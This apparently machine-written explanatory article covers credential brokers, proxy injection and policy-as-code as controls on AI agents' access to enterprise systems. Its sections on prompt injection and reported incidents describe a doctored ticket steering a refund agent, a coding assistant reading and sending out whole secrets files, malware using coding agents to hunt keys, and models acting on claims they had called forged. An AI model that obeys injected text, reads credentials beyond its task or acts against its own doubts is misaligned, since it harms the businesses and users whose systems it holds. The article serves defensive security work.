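# Brokered credentials and policy-as-code: controlling what AI agents can do in enterprise systems

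## Why an AI agent's access to company systems needs its own controls

Brokered credentials and policy-as-code are two security controls that companies place between an AI agent and the systems it works in, such as databases, code repositories, cloud accounts and payment services. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. A credential broker is a service that holds the passwords, keys and tokens those systems require and uses them on the agent's behalf. Policy-as-code means writing access rules in a formal language, which engineers keep under version control and test, and which software checks against each request. Both controls go back to 1970s work on protecting shared computers. They have become more important because agents undermine an assumption that companies have long made when giving credentials to a program.

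### One refund, from ticket to payment

Suppose a shop lets an agent answer support tickets, and a customer writes that the shop charged her twice for a $40 order. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, combines the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, and the ticket into a block of text. From this text the model produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function with given arguments, in this case to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's input. The result shows two charges, and the model produces another tool call to refund $40 on that order.

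No money has moved yet, because the model only outputs text and has no network connection of its own. The harness turns the text into a request to the payment company's API (the interface programs use to order charges and refunds), attaches the shop's API key, and sends it. The payment API checks the key, makes the refund and returns a confirmation, which the model uses to write the customer a reply. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls the line between the model's decision and its effect the execution boundary, and treats it as the only place where anyone can enforce a limit.

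The API key is a credential, which is anything that proves a right to access a system. The payment API uses it for two separate checks, authentication and authorization. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting access to something. The key authenticates the request as the shop's. Whether it also authorizes a refund depends on its scope, the set of operations and resources it permits. A shop in a hurry may well have created a key whose scope includes every charge, refund and customer record in the account.

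The payment API receives an order number, an amount and a valid key, but not the ticket. The request looks the same whether the complaint behind it was honest or fraudulent, and no matter who sends it. An API key of this sort is a bearer credential, which means it works for anyone who has it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) notes that the internet standard for bearer tokens explicitly warns of this danger.

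### The assumption behind secrets managers

The key has to be stored somewhere between refunds. Many companies keep keys in a secrets manager, a service that stores them in encrypted form, releases them to programs that prove their identity, and logs each release. According to Infisical's *Credential Brokering 101*, these products rely on the assumption that the program receiving the secret is deterministic, so nobody can trick it into giving the secret away. The example it gives is a billing service that takes in an amount and returns a receipt.

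Infisical develops a credential broker and has an interest in saying that older tools fall short, but HashiCorp's *Security model* supports the core of its claim. The document describes what Vault, HashiCorp's widely used secrets manager, is meant to withstand, including eavesdropping, tampering with stored data, and access without authentication. HashiCorp explicitly excludes flaws in the programs that connect to Vault. An attacker who compromises such a program and obtains its Vault credentials gets whatever access that program had. Vault's protection ends once a program receives the secret, whether or not the program is deterministic.

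Stopping there was reasonable for a billing service, because programmers wrote it and a reviewer can read every line that touches the key and get any flaw fixed. That trust was never complete, since bugs in ordinary programs have leaked plenty of secrets. An agent has no equivalent lines to review. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional software follows a largely pre-programmed sequence of operations, whereas an agent works out its sequence at run time from the task and whatever text it has in front of it. This makes it hard to set narrow permissions in advance. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), an individual proposal to the internet standards body IETF, describes an agent that needs to write to the messaging service Slack for one task and needs administrator rights on the code host GitHub for the next.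 The easy shortcut is to give the agent one credential that covers both.

An AI agent needs its own controls because outside text can steer it and it has a connection through which it can act. Jin and colleagues explain the problem in roughly these terms. Infisical instead attributes it to non-determinism, which seems slightly off, because a model that always gave the same output for the same input would still follow a malicious instruction, and would do so every time.

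Silverlock observes in *The Agent Access Model*, published on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, that companies designed service accounts, the identities under which software logs in, for long-lived programs such as payroll systems. These accounts often have durable keys with broad scopes. An agent run may last only minutes, but a durable key remains valid afterwards and can be stolen from memory, logs or environment variables. Access that stays live when no task needs it is called standing access. Agents also act faster than the people and alarms that watch them. An agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can read a table and send it away before a monitoring system tuned to human behaviour has finished sampling. And when an agent calls a tool that calls another agent, the record of whom they are acting for can get lost. Cloudflare sells network controls of the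 kind Silverlock recommends, but the mismatch between a one-minute task and a key that lasts for years is clear without relying on his authority.

### Prompt injection

Suppose the customer with the $40 complaint ends her ticket with a line, written like an internal memo, stating that the billing team has approved refunds on all twelve of her orders this year. The harness places that line in the same block of text as the shop's own instructions. If the model responds with twelve refund calls, the harness will send twelve well-formed requests with a valid key.

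Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that steers the agent as if it were an instruction. Security writers call it direct when the attacker addresses the agent through its normal input, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in a web page, document or message that the agent later processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application in a CV that a model is scoring.

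His title refers to an older attack, in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database engine separately, so that it can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and that operation does not distinguish instructions from data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to the operator's instructions, or by marking outside text as data. *Kairos* (2026) likewise describes defences in the prompt or the model as making an agent less likely to follow injected text, without giving a structural guarantee that it won't.

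The shop also can't keep all untrusted text out. *APEX* (2026) points out that agent tasks often depend legitimately on such text, as a summary of a web page depends on the page. A support agent that didn't read tickets would avoid any malicious text in them, but it couldn't answer them.

The shop can limit the consequences of an injection, since its success depends both on how the model reads the text and on the controls around the model, as *GreyZone* (2026) notes. Teams often try to do this in the prompt, with a line such as "never touch production" (the live systems that customers depend on) or "never refund more than $100". *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing, calls such a line "a request rather than a control". It can fail because the model's outputs vary randomly from run to run, because other material crowds the context, or because an injected instruction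 overrides it. A prompt changes the probability that the model emits a forbidden call, but the harness executes every such call unless something checks it first. If the model emits a forbidden call on one ticket in ten thousand and the shop handles a hundred thousand tickets a month, there will be ten violations a month even without an attack. A check in ordinary code between the model and the payment API would stop all ten, provided that its rule covered them.

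A model's stated doubts can be a poor safeguard. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested how models handle forged claims in their context and found that some call a tool after stating that the claim behind the call is forged. In a fully logged re-run, 25 of 509 executions contained both the doubt and the action in a single response. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, held back once they had detected the forgery. The weakness therefore varies by model, and a company that switches models may acquire it without noticing.

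System prompts are still useful. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites an incident report according to which the production harness and system prompt can cut a model's measured propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That large reduction is worth having, but it does not rule out a compromise.

### Three older ideas

Long before language models existed, Saltzer and Schroeder set out two principles that engineers now apply to agents. Under least privilege, every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. For the refund agent, that would mean a key that can make refunds but cannot create charges or export the customer list. A key that works only for the order in question would be better still. Silverlock remarks that for human staff, least privilege is often a policy that someone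 reviews every quarter, while for large numbers of short-lived agents, a system has to apply it in real time.

Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Under this principle, the system must check the agent's authority for each refund, even within the same ticket.

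The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics about its own use in the system directory where it was stored, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

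The operating system checked this request and allowed it because the compiler had the authority to write to the billing file, even though the user did not. Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. Limiting the licence to the statistics file would have protected the billing file, but a user could still have named the statistics file as the output and overwritten it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for her output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because she would never have had one.

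The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. It acts with the shop's authority over payments, but the customer's text helps determine the order number and the amount. Engineers could rebuild the compiler to keep its two authorities apart, but David C regards a language model as "inherently confusable", with no internal separation to repair. He repeats a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would prohibit the refund agent, because customers can't issue refunds. A shop that wants automatic refunds therefore has to accept that strangers can confuse its agent, and decide how much to let the agent do.

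### What each control decides

Brokering handles the part of that decision about who holds the key, and policy code handles which requests go through. For the refund, the harness would now send its request without a key. A policy enforcement point, a component in the request's path, holds the request and sends its details to a policy decision point, which checks them against the rules and returns allow or deny. If the request is allowed, the broker adds the real key and forwards it. In another design, the broker gives the agent a short-lived token with narrow rights.

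Brokered credentials and policy-as-code each leave a large gap when used alone. An agent that holds no secret can still invoke an authorized but destructive operation, as Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge about their own company's product in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. They rated threats on a scale up to 25, before and after the product took custody of the credentials. The risk from a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, indirect prompt injection from 25 to 12, and a connection with excessive rights only from 20 to 15. The scores are the developers' judgment rather than measurements, but the order is what one would expect, because keeping a key from the agent doesn't limit what the key can do.

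Policy code can narrow it, if the rule is the right one. A rule that capped each refund at the value of its order would let all twelve refunds from the doctored ticket through, but a rule that tied the refund to the order under complaint would stop eleven of them. Neither rule would help if the customer falsely claimed that a parcel had never arrived. The shop would lose $40 even though the refund was for the correct order and within the limit, and the broker kept the key throughout.

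## How credentials leak through AI agents

A leaked payment key could cost the shop far more than the $40 it loses when a customer lies about a parcel, because anyone who has the key can send requests straight to the payment company, bypassing the agent and its rules. Kenney and colleagues divide such a leak into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence.

### One key through five stages

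Introduction happens when a reusable secret enters something the agent handles, such as a user's message, a prompt template, a source file or a tool's configuration. Suppose a developer at the shop, rushing to get the refund tool working, writes the payment key into the system prompt. Any colleague who can open the agent's settings can now read the key.

Propagation begins with the next ticket. The harness sends the system prompt to the model on every call, and the key goes with it. Other systems then store the text again, because their job is to keep text and make it easy to find. Kenney and colleagues list six places where copies come to rest. The readers vary from one installation to another, but these are the usual ones:

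| Where the copy rests | How it gets there | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model context | The harness includes the key in the text it sends | The company that runs the model |
| Conversation history | The chat application saves the exchange | The user, the application's administrators, and anyone who breaks into the account |
| Execution logs | The harness records tool calls and their results | Engineers, and staff of any outside monitoring service |
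| Memory and vector stores (databases that look up text by similarity of meaning) | The agent saves passages for later use | Later sessions, including other people's if they share the store |
| Generated code | The model writes the key into a script | Everyone with access to the code repository |
| Error messages | A failed request returns details of what the program sent | The agent, and anyone who reads the error reports |

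An agent may hold a key for weeks without harm until something causes it to disclose or misuse the key. The cause can be a prompt injection, a malicious tool response, a user extracting the system prompt, or an ordinary model error. For example, if a customer asks why her refund failed, the model might reply with the failed command, including the key, leaving a copy in her inbox.

Execution is the use of the key, and the damage depends on the key's scope. A broad key lets its holder read or delete data, publish material, run up computing bills or reach other systems. Using a key can also leave another copy of it in server logs, because some services expect the key in the request URL and servers routinely log URLs. Server operators can read those logs.

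In the last stage, persistence, the key still works outside the agent, the session and the company's control. The shop can't delete a thief's copy, so it has to revoke the key, which many companies evidently don't do. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, found that more than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to its Help Net Security article *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026).

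Kenney and colleagues call introduction and propagation "eliminable by construction". If no reusable credential enters the text the model sees or the environment its code runs in, most of the places in the table never receive one. Execution and persistence remain a problem, since the broker may hold a broad key that never expires. Eliminating the two earlier stages also depends on keeping reusable credentials out of both the text and the environment, and how easily a company can do that varies with the cause of the leak.

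### Keys pasted into a prompt or a tool's configuration

Employees paste keys into chats because it is the quickest way to get an agent into a system it has no connection to. The key then stays in the conversation history, and attackers collect these histories. *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Microsoft found a malicious browser extension harvesting conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The extension had more than 600,000 installs and affected almost 10,000 organisations. The attacker would have received any key pasted into those conversations without having to trick the model.

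Configuration files hold keys for a similar reason. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and developers often set up a connection by copying a published example. If the example has a key typed into a local file, they do the same. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* reports that GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets exposed in MCP configuration files. Nearly 20% were Google API keys, and 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which commonly include the database password.

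Brokering prevents leaks through configuration files, because the file only has to name a connection and the broker supplies the key. It also removes the usual reason for pasting keys into chat, but it can't stop an employee who has a key from typing it, and may even give her a new reason to. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an employee whose AI assistant apparently could not read certain internal pages through the company's official MCP connection to Confluence, a documentation platform. The employee asked whether creating an API token would offer another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. No broker would have held that token. Kenney and colleagues recommend that companies detect and block anything that looks like a credential in chat input, and offer a one-click connection instead. Offering the connection seems more important than blocking, since people who can't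 do their work by the approved route tend to find another.

### Keys read during normal work

TechRadar also reports a leak that involved no attack and no one pasting in data, which the network security company NordLayer says its monitoring product observed. A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token for GitLab, a code-hosting service, in an environment file (a text file of settings that a program loads at startup). The same file contained production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

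The assistant needed one line of this file but read all of it, in 10 separate sessions over three weeks. Each time, the harness sent the contents to an external AI service. The assistant then started work in a fresh copy of the project that had no environment file, so it retrieved every environment variable on the computer (settings the operating system passes to running programs), which exposed more passwords. It did not output a warning until after this, when it wrote "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output" and recommended replacing the credentials.

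The account comes from NordLayer, which sells the product that caught the leak, and TechRadar reports no later misuse of the passwords. But the mechanism is ordinary enough to be credible. A human engineer looking for a setting would also read the settings file, but she could do so on her own computer without sending the file to another company. An assistant that runs on an outside provider's model sends the file to that provider by reading it. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika explains that such assistants don't carry rules from one session to the next, so the first leak didn't make the tenth less likely.

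Many teams would try to prevent this with a file-ignore list, which names files that the assistant's file-reading tool must skip. In NordLayer's case, the project's own instructions told the assistant to get the GitLab token from that file, so the list would have conflicted with the task and somebody would soon have made an exception.

Even without an exception, an ignore list restricts only the tools that check it. A coding assistant usually also has a shell, where it can run nearly any program the engineer could, including a one-line command that prints the file. A test script that loads the settings and lists them when it crashes might also reveal the file's contents. The harness could search each command for the forbidden file name, but a command that searches a whole folder for the word "token" can read the file without naming it. The list doesn't protect environment variables at all,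 since a program can print them without opening any file in the project. An ignore list is worth having because it will prevent some careless reads, but it can't keep a secret from a program that runs with the engineer's rights on the engineer's computer.

A broker that authenticated the assistant's GitLab requests would have reduced the risk of this leak, because the assistant would have had no reason to open the file. But the production passwords would still have been on the machine, where the assistant could have found them the next time it searched for a missing setting. To eliminate the risk, the company would also have had to move the passwords elsewhere or run the assistant in an isolated environment without them.

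### Keys sent out under prompt injection

An attacker who can get an agent to read their text may be able to deliberately cause the kind of leak that happened by accident at NordLayer's customer. The attack works only if the agent can access a key and send text out, for example through a web request or a public comment.

Software pipelines often give an agent both credentials and untrusted content. In June, Microsoft (2026) disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs a coding agent inside a project's automated GitHub workflows, could expose those workflows' secrets when the agent processed untrusted content. Such workflows commonly hold the credentials for publishing a release or updating a live system. On a public project, any stranger can supply untrusted content by opening an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request.

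Under brokering, an injected instruction to print the key fails because the agent doesn't have it. This matters a good deal because Kenney and colleagues cite a benchmark of ten defences against prompt injection, none of which proved robust. But the agent can still act through the broker's connection, so it could, for example, fetch customer records and post them in a comment.

An agent hijacked by prompt injection could also fetch other secrets. If the brokered connection leads to a company wiki that contains a database password, the password can come back in a response and enter the model's context. A proxy that adds the key to outgoing requests doesn't necessarily check the responses. Brokering therefore keeps the brokered key from being disclosed, but it only reduces what an injection can obtain.

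### Keys written into committed code

An agent with a key in its context can write a script that contains the key and works immediately. If the developer commits the script, saving it to the project's history in the version-control system Git, everyone with access to the repository can read the key. If the repository is public, anyone on the internet can read it.

GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security. More than 1.2 million were keys for AI services, an increase of 81%. Commits co-authored with Claude Code leaked secrets at roughly double the baseline rate.

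GitGuardian has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, and Kenney and colleagues list reasons for caution that would apply to any vendor's count. The total depends on which patterns the detectors recognise, what the company defines as a secret and how it treats duplicates. A detected string may be a key that has expired or was never used.

The 34% growth rate for 2025 doesn't match GitGuardian's previous report, which Kenney and colleagues quote as counting 23,770,171 secrets in 2024. Against that figure, the rise is about 20.5%, while a 34% rise would imply a 2024 total of only about 21.4 million. Perhaps GitGuardian recounted 2024 with newer methods. The number rose either way, but the 34% shouldn't carry much weight, and part of any rise may simply reflect more people committing more code. There is stronger evidence that leaked keys are common and long-lived, since Kenney and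 colleagues also cite a 2019 academic study by Meli, McNiece and Reaves, who found the same and had no product to sell.

The figure for Claude Code is even harder to interpret. GitGuardian attributes the doubled rate to speed rather than to one uniquely careless assistant. In its account, developers connect services and commit working prototypes before anyone has decided where to store the keys. If so, the rate partly reflects the kind of project people build with an assistant, and the same developers might leak nearly as many keys when they write prototypes by hand. A fair test would compare similar projects with and without the assistant. The figure is a reason to check agent-assisted code for keys, but it doesn't establish how many of them the agent put there.

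Deleting the key afterwards doesn't help much, because Git keeps every earlier snapshot. GitGuardian tested how easily an agent finds credentials in a repository, using ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents plan and carry out penetration tests (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses). The version tested had no dedicated secrets scanner, and the simulated repository contained nine credentials in configuration files, old commits and side branches. Help Net Security reports that the agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated. It started searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security assessment. One of the keys it recovered was an AWS cloud key that the researchers had removed in the next commit. The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the experiment covers only discovery.

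Brokering reduces new leaks of this sort because an agent can't write down a key it has never seen. But the finished program still needs a way to authenticate when it runs outside the agent's broker, and a developer in a hurry may hardcode a key at that point. Keys already in the history remain there and stay valid until somebody revokes them.

### Keys stolen from the agent's machine

Malware has long searched computers for passwords, and it can now use a coding agent the victim has already installed to do the searching. In August 2025 attackers spread malware known as s1ngularity through doctored packages of Nx, a tool for building software. The malware looked for the coding agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q CLI on developers' computers. It ran any it found with options that loosened the agent's restrictions, and told the agent to search for secrets and SSH keys, which give access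 to remote machines. The attack leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims, according to Help Net Security.

Running the broker on another machine limits what malware can steal from a developer's computer, because the broker's keys aren't stored there. SSH keys and other personal credentials remain on the computer unless the company brokers those too. Malware can also pose as the agent and send its own requests through the broker for as long as it runs on the computer. But the company can end that access by disconnecting the computer, while a stolen key would keep working elsewhere.

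The broker becomes a more valuable target because it holds many keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues mention that in June 2024 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets that customers stored for their hosted applications. It advised affected users to replace them. Kenney and colleagues stress that the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruders took or abused every secret.

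### From a GitHub search to a key vault in five minutes

Attackers have since used ARTEX in real intrusions. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), published on 5 November, reports that attackers used it to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which programs use to prove their identity when requesting access to a company's systems. By the end of the month, Microsoft had seen six groups use ARTEX, some state-sponsored and some financially motivated, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

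In one of the intrusions Microsoft disclosed, an AI agent searched public GitHub and found an application's secret. The agent used the secret to sign in to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, as a service principal, an account that belongs to an application rather than a person. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was pulling data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secrets manager. According to GitGuardian's retelling for Help Net Security, a batch of requests to the vault had failed because they used the wrong API version. About 28 seconds later, the agent sent requests with the correct version and the same secrets, and they succeeded.

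Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure comes from a single observed case and is not an average. Accounts also differ on the tool used. GitGuardian says ARTEX was behind the intrusion, whereas Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributes this case to agentic software in general. GitGuardian also says the correction needed no human help, but Microsoft is less definite and, according to Infobae, treats such corrections as indications of how the agents behave. The case also doesn't show that an AI agent leaked the secret, since a developer may well have committed it by hand.

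The vault worked as designed, but the application it released data to had authenticated with a password exposed in a public repository. Any vault or broker that accepts a long-lived secret as proof of identity has the same weakness. Microsoft recommends managed identities where a service supports them, according to Infobae. These let an application authenticate without its developers storing a secret in the code.

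Fast attacks also leave a company less time to respond. GitHub scans the full history of public repositories and alerts the owner to exposed credentials, but an alert read an hour later is far too late to stop a five-minute intrusion. Automatic revocation would be faster, but GitGuardian warns that it will cause an outage unless the team first knows which applications depend on the key. For now, speed also makes the attacks easier to detect. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre finds that agentic attack tools "trade stealth for speed", as Help Net Security reports, and their bursts of varied requests stand out in logs, although the sign-in doesn't because it uses a valid credential.

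Microsoft traced another Azure intrusion to a group it tracks as Storm-3168, also known as JadePuffer, which used valid credentials from two compromised service principals. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* reports that the group used one for more than 300 successful discovery operations over about 15.5 hours and the other to destroy resources. The main phase of the destruction lasted about seven minutes and included more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts. Most of the targeted accounts were deleted.

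An employee of the victim had earlier posted the secret of one of these identities in a public GitHub issue. Somebody later edited the message, but the secret remained readable in the edit history, according to Clubic's *Cette attaque pilotée par IA a ravagé un environnement Azure*. Microsoft could not confirm that the attackers got in that way. The deletions succeeded because the roles the company had assigned to the identity allowed them. Those that failed did so because the API version was wrong or the company had placed a lock on the resource itself.

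## Proxies that add the credential after the request leaves the agent

In proxy injection, the agent sends its request without the key, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) adds the key before the request reaches the service. The payment company receives the same request it would have received from a harness holding the key.

### One refund through a proxy

Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* follows a call to GitHub through Agent Vault, the company's open-source broker. The shop's refund would go through the same steps. Someone at the shop first stores the payment key in the broker, with a rule naming the service it is for. The harness gets only a placeholder, such as `__payment_key__`.

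When the model produces the refund call, the harness builds the usual request to the payment API and puts the placeholder where the key would go. The environment variable `HTTPS_PROXY` on the agent's machine directs outgoing web traffic to the broker instead of straight to the payment company. The broker checks which agent has connected, finds the rule for the payment company's address and decrypts the real key into its own memory. It replaces the placeholder with the key and forwards the request. The payment API makes the refund and returns a confirmation through the broker to the harness. If an injected instruction made the agent print all its environment variables, the attacker would get the placeholder instead of the real key.

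The placeholder isn't secret, so the broker needs another way to identify the agent. Otherwise anyone who could connect to the broker could make refunds. Infisical advises companies to keep brokers on a private network for this reason. In Hartman's design, the agent presents a session token, which is also a credential but works only at the broker. Jin and colleagues run their broker, CapSeal, on the agent's own machine, where it uses the operating system to identify which process is connecting, so a process can't get around the check by giving a false name.

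Encryption complicates the swap because requests to an API normally travel under TLS, the encryption used in HTTPS, which an ordinary proxy can forward but not read or change. One solution is to use the broker as a local endpoint. Engineers configure the harness to send requests to the broker as if it were the payment API, and the broker opens its own encrypted connection to the real API. This is simple, but every tool has to accept a changed address.

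The other solution is for the broker to intercept the connection. It presents a certificate in the payment company's name, signed by a certificate authority that the shop has created and configured the agent's machine to trust. The agent's command-line tools and software libraries then work largely as before, which is why Infisical prefers this approach. But the broker can read everything it intercepts, and anyone who steals the authority's private key can impersonate any website to that machine. Some programs have their own list of trusted authorities and reject the connection until somebody adds the new one.

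### Tying the key to one destination

The doctored ticket could tell the agent to send a request to the attacker's server, with the placeholder in the usual position. If the broker swapped the placeholder in every request, it would send the attacker the real key, even though the agent never saw it. The rule naming the key's destination prevents this, because the broker adds the payment key only to requests for that address.

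A destination rule may not be enough if the broker can insert the credential in too many parts of the request. Infisical says Agent Vault replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in the outgoing request, so it works with services that expect the key in a header (a labelled field sent with the request), a URL parameter or elsewhere. If that includes the request body, an injected instruction could get the agent to post the placeholder as a public GitHub comment. The request would go to a permitted destination, and the broker would publish the real token. Replacing the placeholder only in the field where the service expects its key would prevent this, but someone would have to configure that field correctly for every service.

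Redirects are another risk. A service can respond to a request by redirecting the client to a different address, and a proxy that follows the redirect with the key still attached could send the key to an address no rule allows. Kenney and colleagues recommend blocking redirects that would do this.

### Model A in the CB4A draft

Hartman's CB4A draft describes three ways for a broker to give agents access. Proxy injection is Model A, the proxy gateway, which he says gives the strongest isolation of the three because the agent never sees, holds or transmits a real credential. The broker can also inspect, log and filter each request and response. Model A works with any API because the service doesn't have to support short-lived tokens.

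Hartman also lists the drawbacks. Every call makes two network hops instead of one. If the proxy fails, every agent behind it loses access, and at high volume the proxy becomes a bottleneck. It also has to support the request and response format of every API it handles.

Whether the last drawback applies depends on what the proxy is for. To insert a key, the proxy only needs to know where the key goes, so Model A can work with any API. To refuse a refund larger than the order, the proxy would have to find the order number and the amount in the payment company's format, and look up the order. For this, Red Hat's *The last mile* proposes one gateway, one policy engine and many adapters, which let the gateway work with each external service in the way that service requires.

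Hartman published version 00 of the draft on 29 March 2026, and it expired on 30 September. The IETF's document tracker listed no newer version in late August. The IETF allows such drafts to be cited only as work in progress, so CB4A is best read as one security specialist's design rather than an emerging standard.

Hartman prefers Model B, in which the agent holds a short-lived token, and reserves Model A, the proxy, for services that can't check whether a token's sender is its rightful holder. He discourages Model C, in which the broker hands over the real key and revokes it afterwards. Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, thinks this order is backwards for most enterprises. He argues that GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys and most business software's tokens come without any such check, and that even a short-lived token is a secret that can be reused until it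 expires. Posta's company, Solo.io, sells a gateway built on Model A. However, Hartman also lists the reusability of tokens as a weakness of Model B, and a company can verify Posta's claim about missing checks by reviewing the services its agents use.

Posta also explains how a proxy gets credentials that belong to individual employees. Suppose Alice's agent needs her GitHub account. Her company's login system can't issue a GitHub token, because GitHub requires Alice's consent. She logs in to the gateway once, when her agent connects. On the agent's first GitHub call, the gateway finds no token for her, so it returns an error with a link. Alice opens the link and approves the access, and the gateway stores the resulting tokens under her identity. It then adds her token to the agent's later GitHub calls, so the agent acts with Alice's rights rather than those of a shared administrator account.

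### A sidecar for a fleet of healthcare agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a version of Model A designed for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The agents can run shell commands, read files and call outside services. The proxy is a sidecar, a second container (an isolated package of software) that runs alongside the agent's. The agent sends a request to an address on its own machine, and the sidecar adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. The sidecar holds the keys for Anthropic, GitHub, Google Cloud and the project-management service Linear, and it limits the rate, size and destination of requests.

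An audit of the fleet on 11 March 2026 shows why the company wanted this. The auditor, itself an AI agent, found 12 credentials in one agent's `.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs whenever a shell starts. They included a GitHub token and credentials for AWS's AI service. On the same machine, every user account could read the configuration file containing all the agent's stored credentials. The equivalent file on a second machine had the same problem, and a third machine had an AWS key in its `.bashrc`. The company fixed these four high-severity findings the same day by removing the lines and tightening the file permissions. Two machines still had credentials in workspace settings files, which the auditor rated medium severity. The other six machines had no findings above low severity.

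Maiti says the correction included backing up the `.bashrc` files. He doesn't mention replacing the keys, and backing up a file that contains 12 keys creates another copy of them.

Maiti claims that the sidecar eliminates this class of exposure. The reasoning holds for keys that exist only in the sidecar, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports results from a 90-day deployment, while the dated steps run from 3 February to 11 March, about five weeks. Maiti calls the sidecar arrangement the "current migration target", and in the latest installed version the agents still kept their credentials in settings files with tightened permissions. The audit is good evidence that keys scatter across a real fleet within weeks, but he reports no test of the sidecar, so it doesn't show that the sidecar stops this.

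Infisical would object to the sidecar's location. Two containers on one machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single exploitable flaw there could let the agent reach the broker's keys. Infisical recommends a separate host, but one close to the agent to limit delay, because an agent may make hundreds of calls in a row. Maiti's answer is gVisor, which makes an escape harder by handling most of the agent's operating system requests itself, so that few reach the real kernel. For a payment key with broad scope, a separate host still seems worth the small delay.

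### Typed operations instead of free-form requests

A proxy that adds a key to any request for the right address leaves the agent free to choose the rest of the request. Jin and colleagues designed CapSeal to remove much of that freedom. The agent must ask the broker for a capability, which is permission to perform one kind of operation, and can then fill in only the details that the operation allows.

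To make a refund, the agent would first register a session with the broker. It would then request a capability that names the payment key, the permitted method, address and path, and a schema listing the fields the request body may contain and their types. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only in that session. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the expiry time and the number of uses left. It also checks a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp, which together prevent replay of a recorded request. The broker rejects any authorization header the agent supplies, and before using the key, it denies any request whose body doesn't fit the schema. It also removes credentials from responses, which a simple proxy might not do.

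CapSeal restricts remote logins over SSH more tightly than SSH forwarding, which developers often use to let a program log in elsewhere with the user's key without seeing it. With forwarding, an agent couldn't leak the key, but it could use the key on any server that accepts it. CapSeal therefore runs the remote command itself. The capability fixes the server, the user name and the beginning of the command, and it limits the number of arguments and the amount of output. It also fixes the server's cryptographic identity, so CapSeal won't connect to an impostor using the server's name.

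Typed operations can limit what an injection achieves, but only to the level of detail in the type. For example, a refund schema that requires an order number and an amount would still accept an order other than the one the customer complained about.

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines in which the agent held the secret directly. They ran scripted prompts against HTTP and SSH servers on a local machine. For each protocol, they tested a legitimate task, an attempt to make the agent reveal the secret, and an attempt to use the secret outside its permitted scope. Their confidence intervals correspond to about 100 trials per scenario.

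| Outcome | Two baselines with direct secrets | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP key disclosed | 100% of trials | 0% |
| SSH secret disclosed | 0% | 0% |
| Secret used outside its scope | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate task completed | 100% | 100% |

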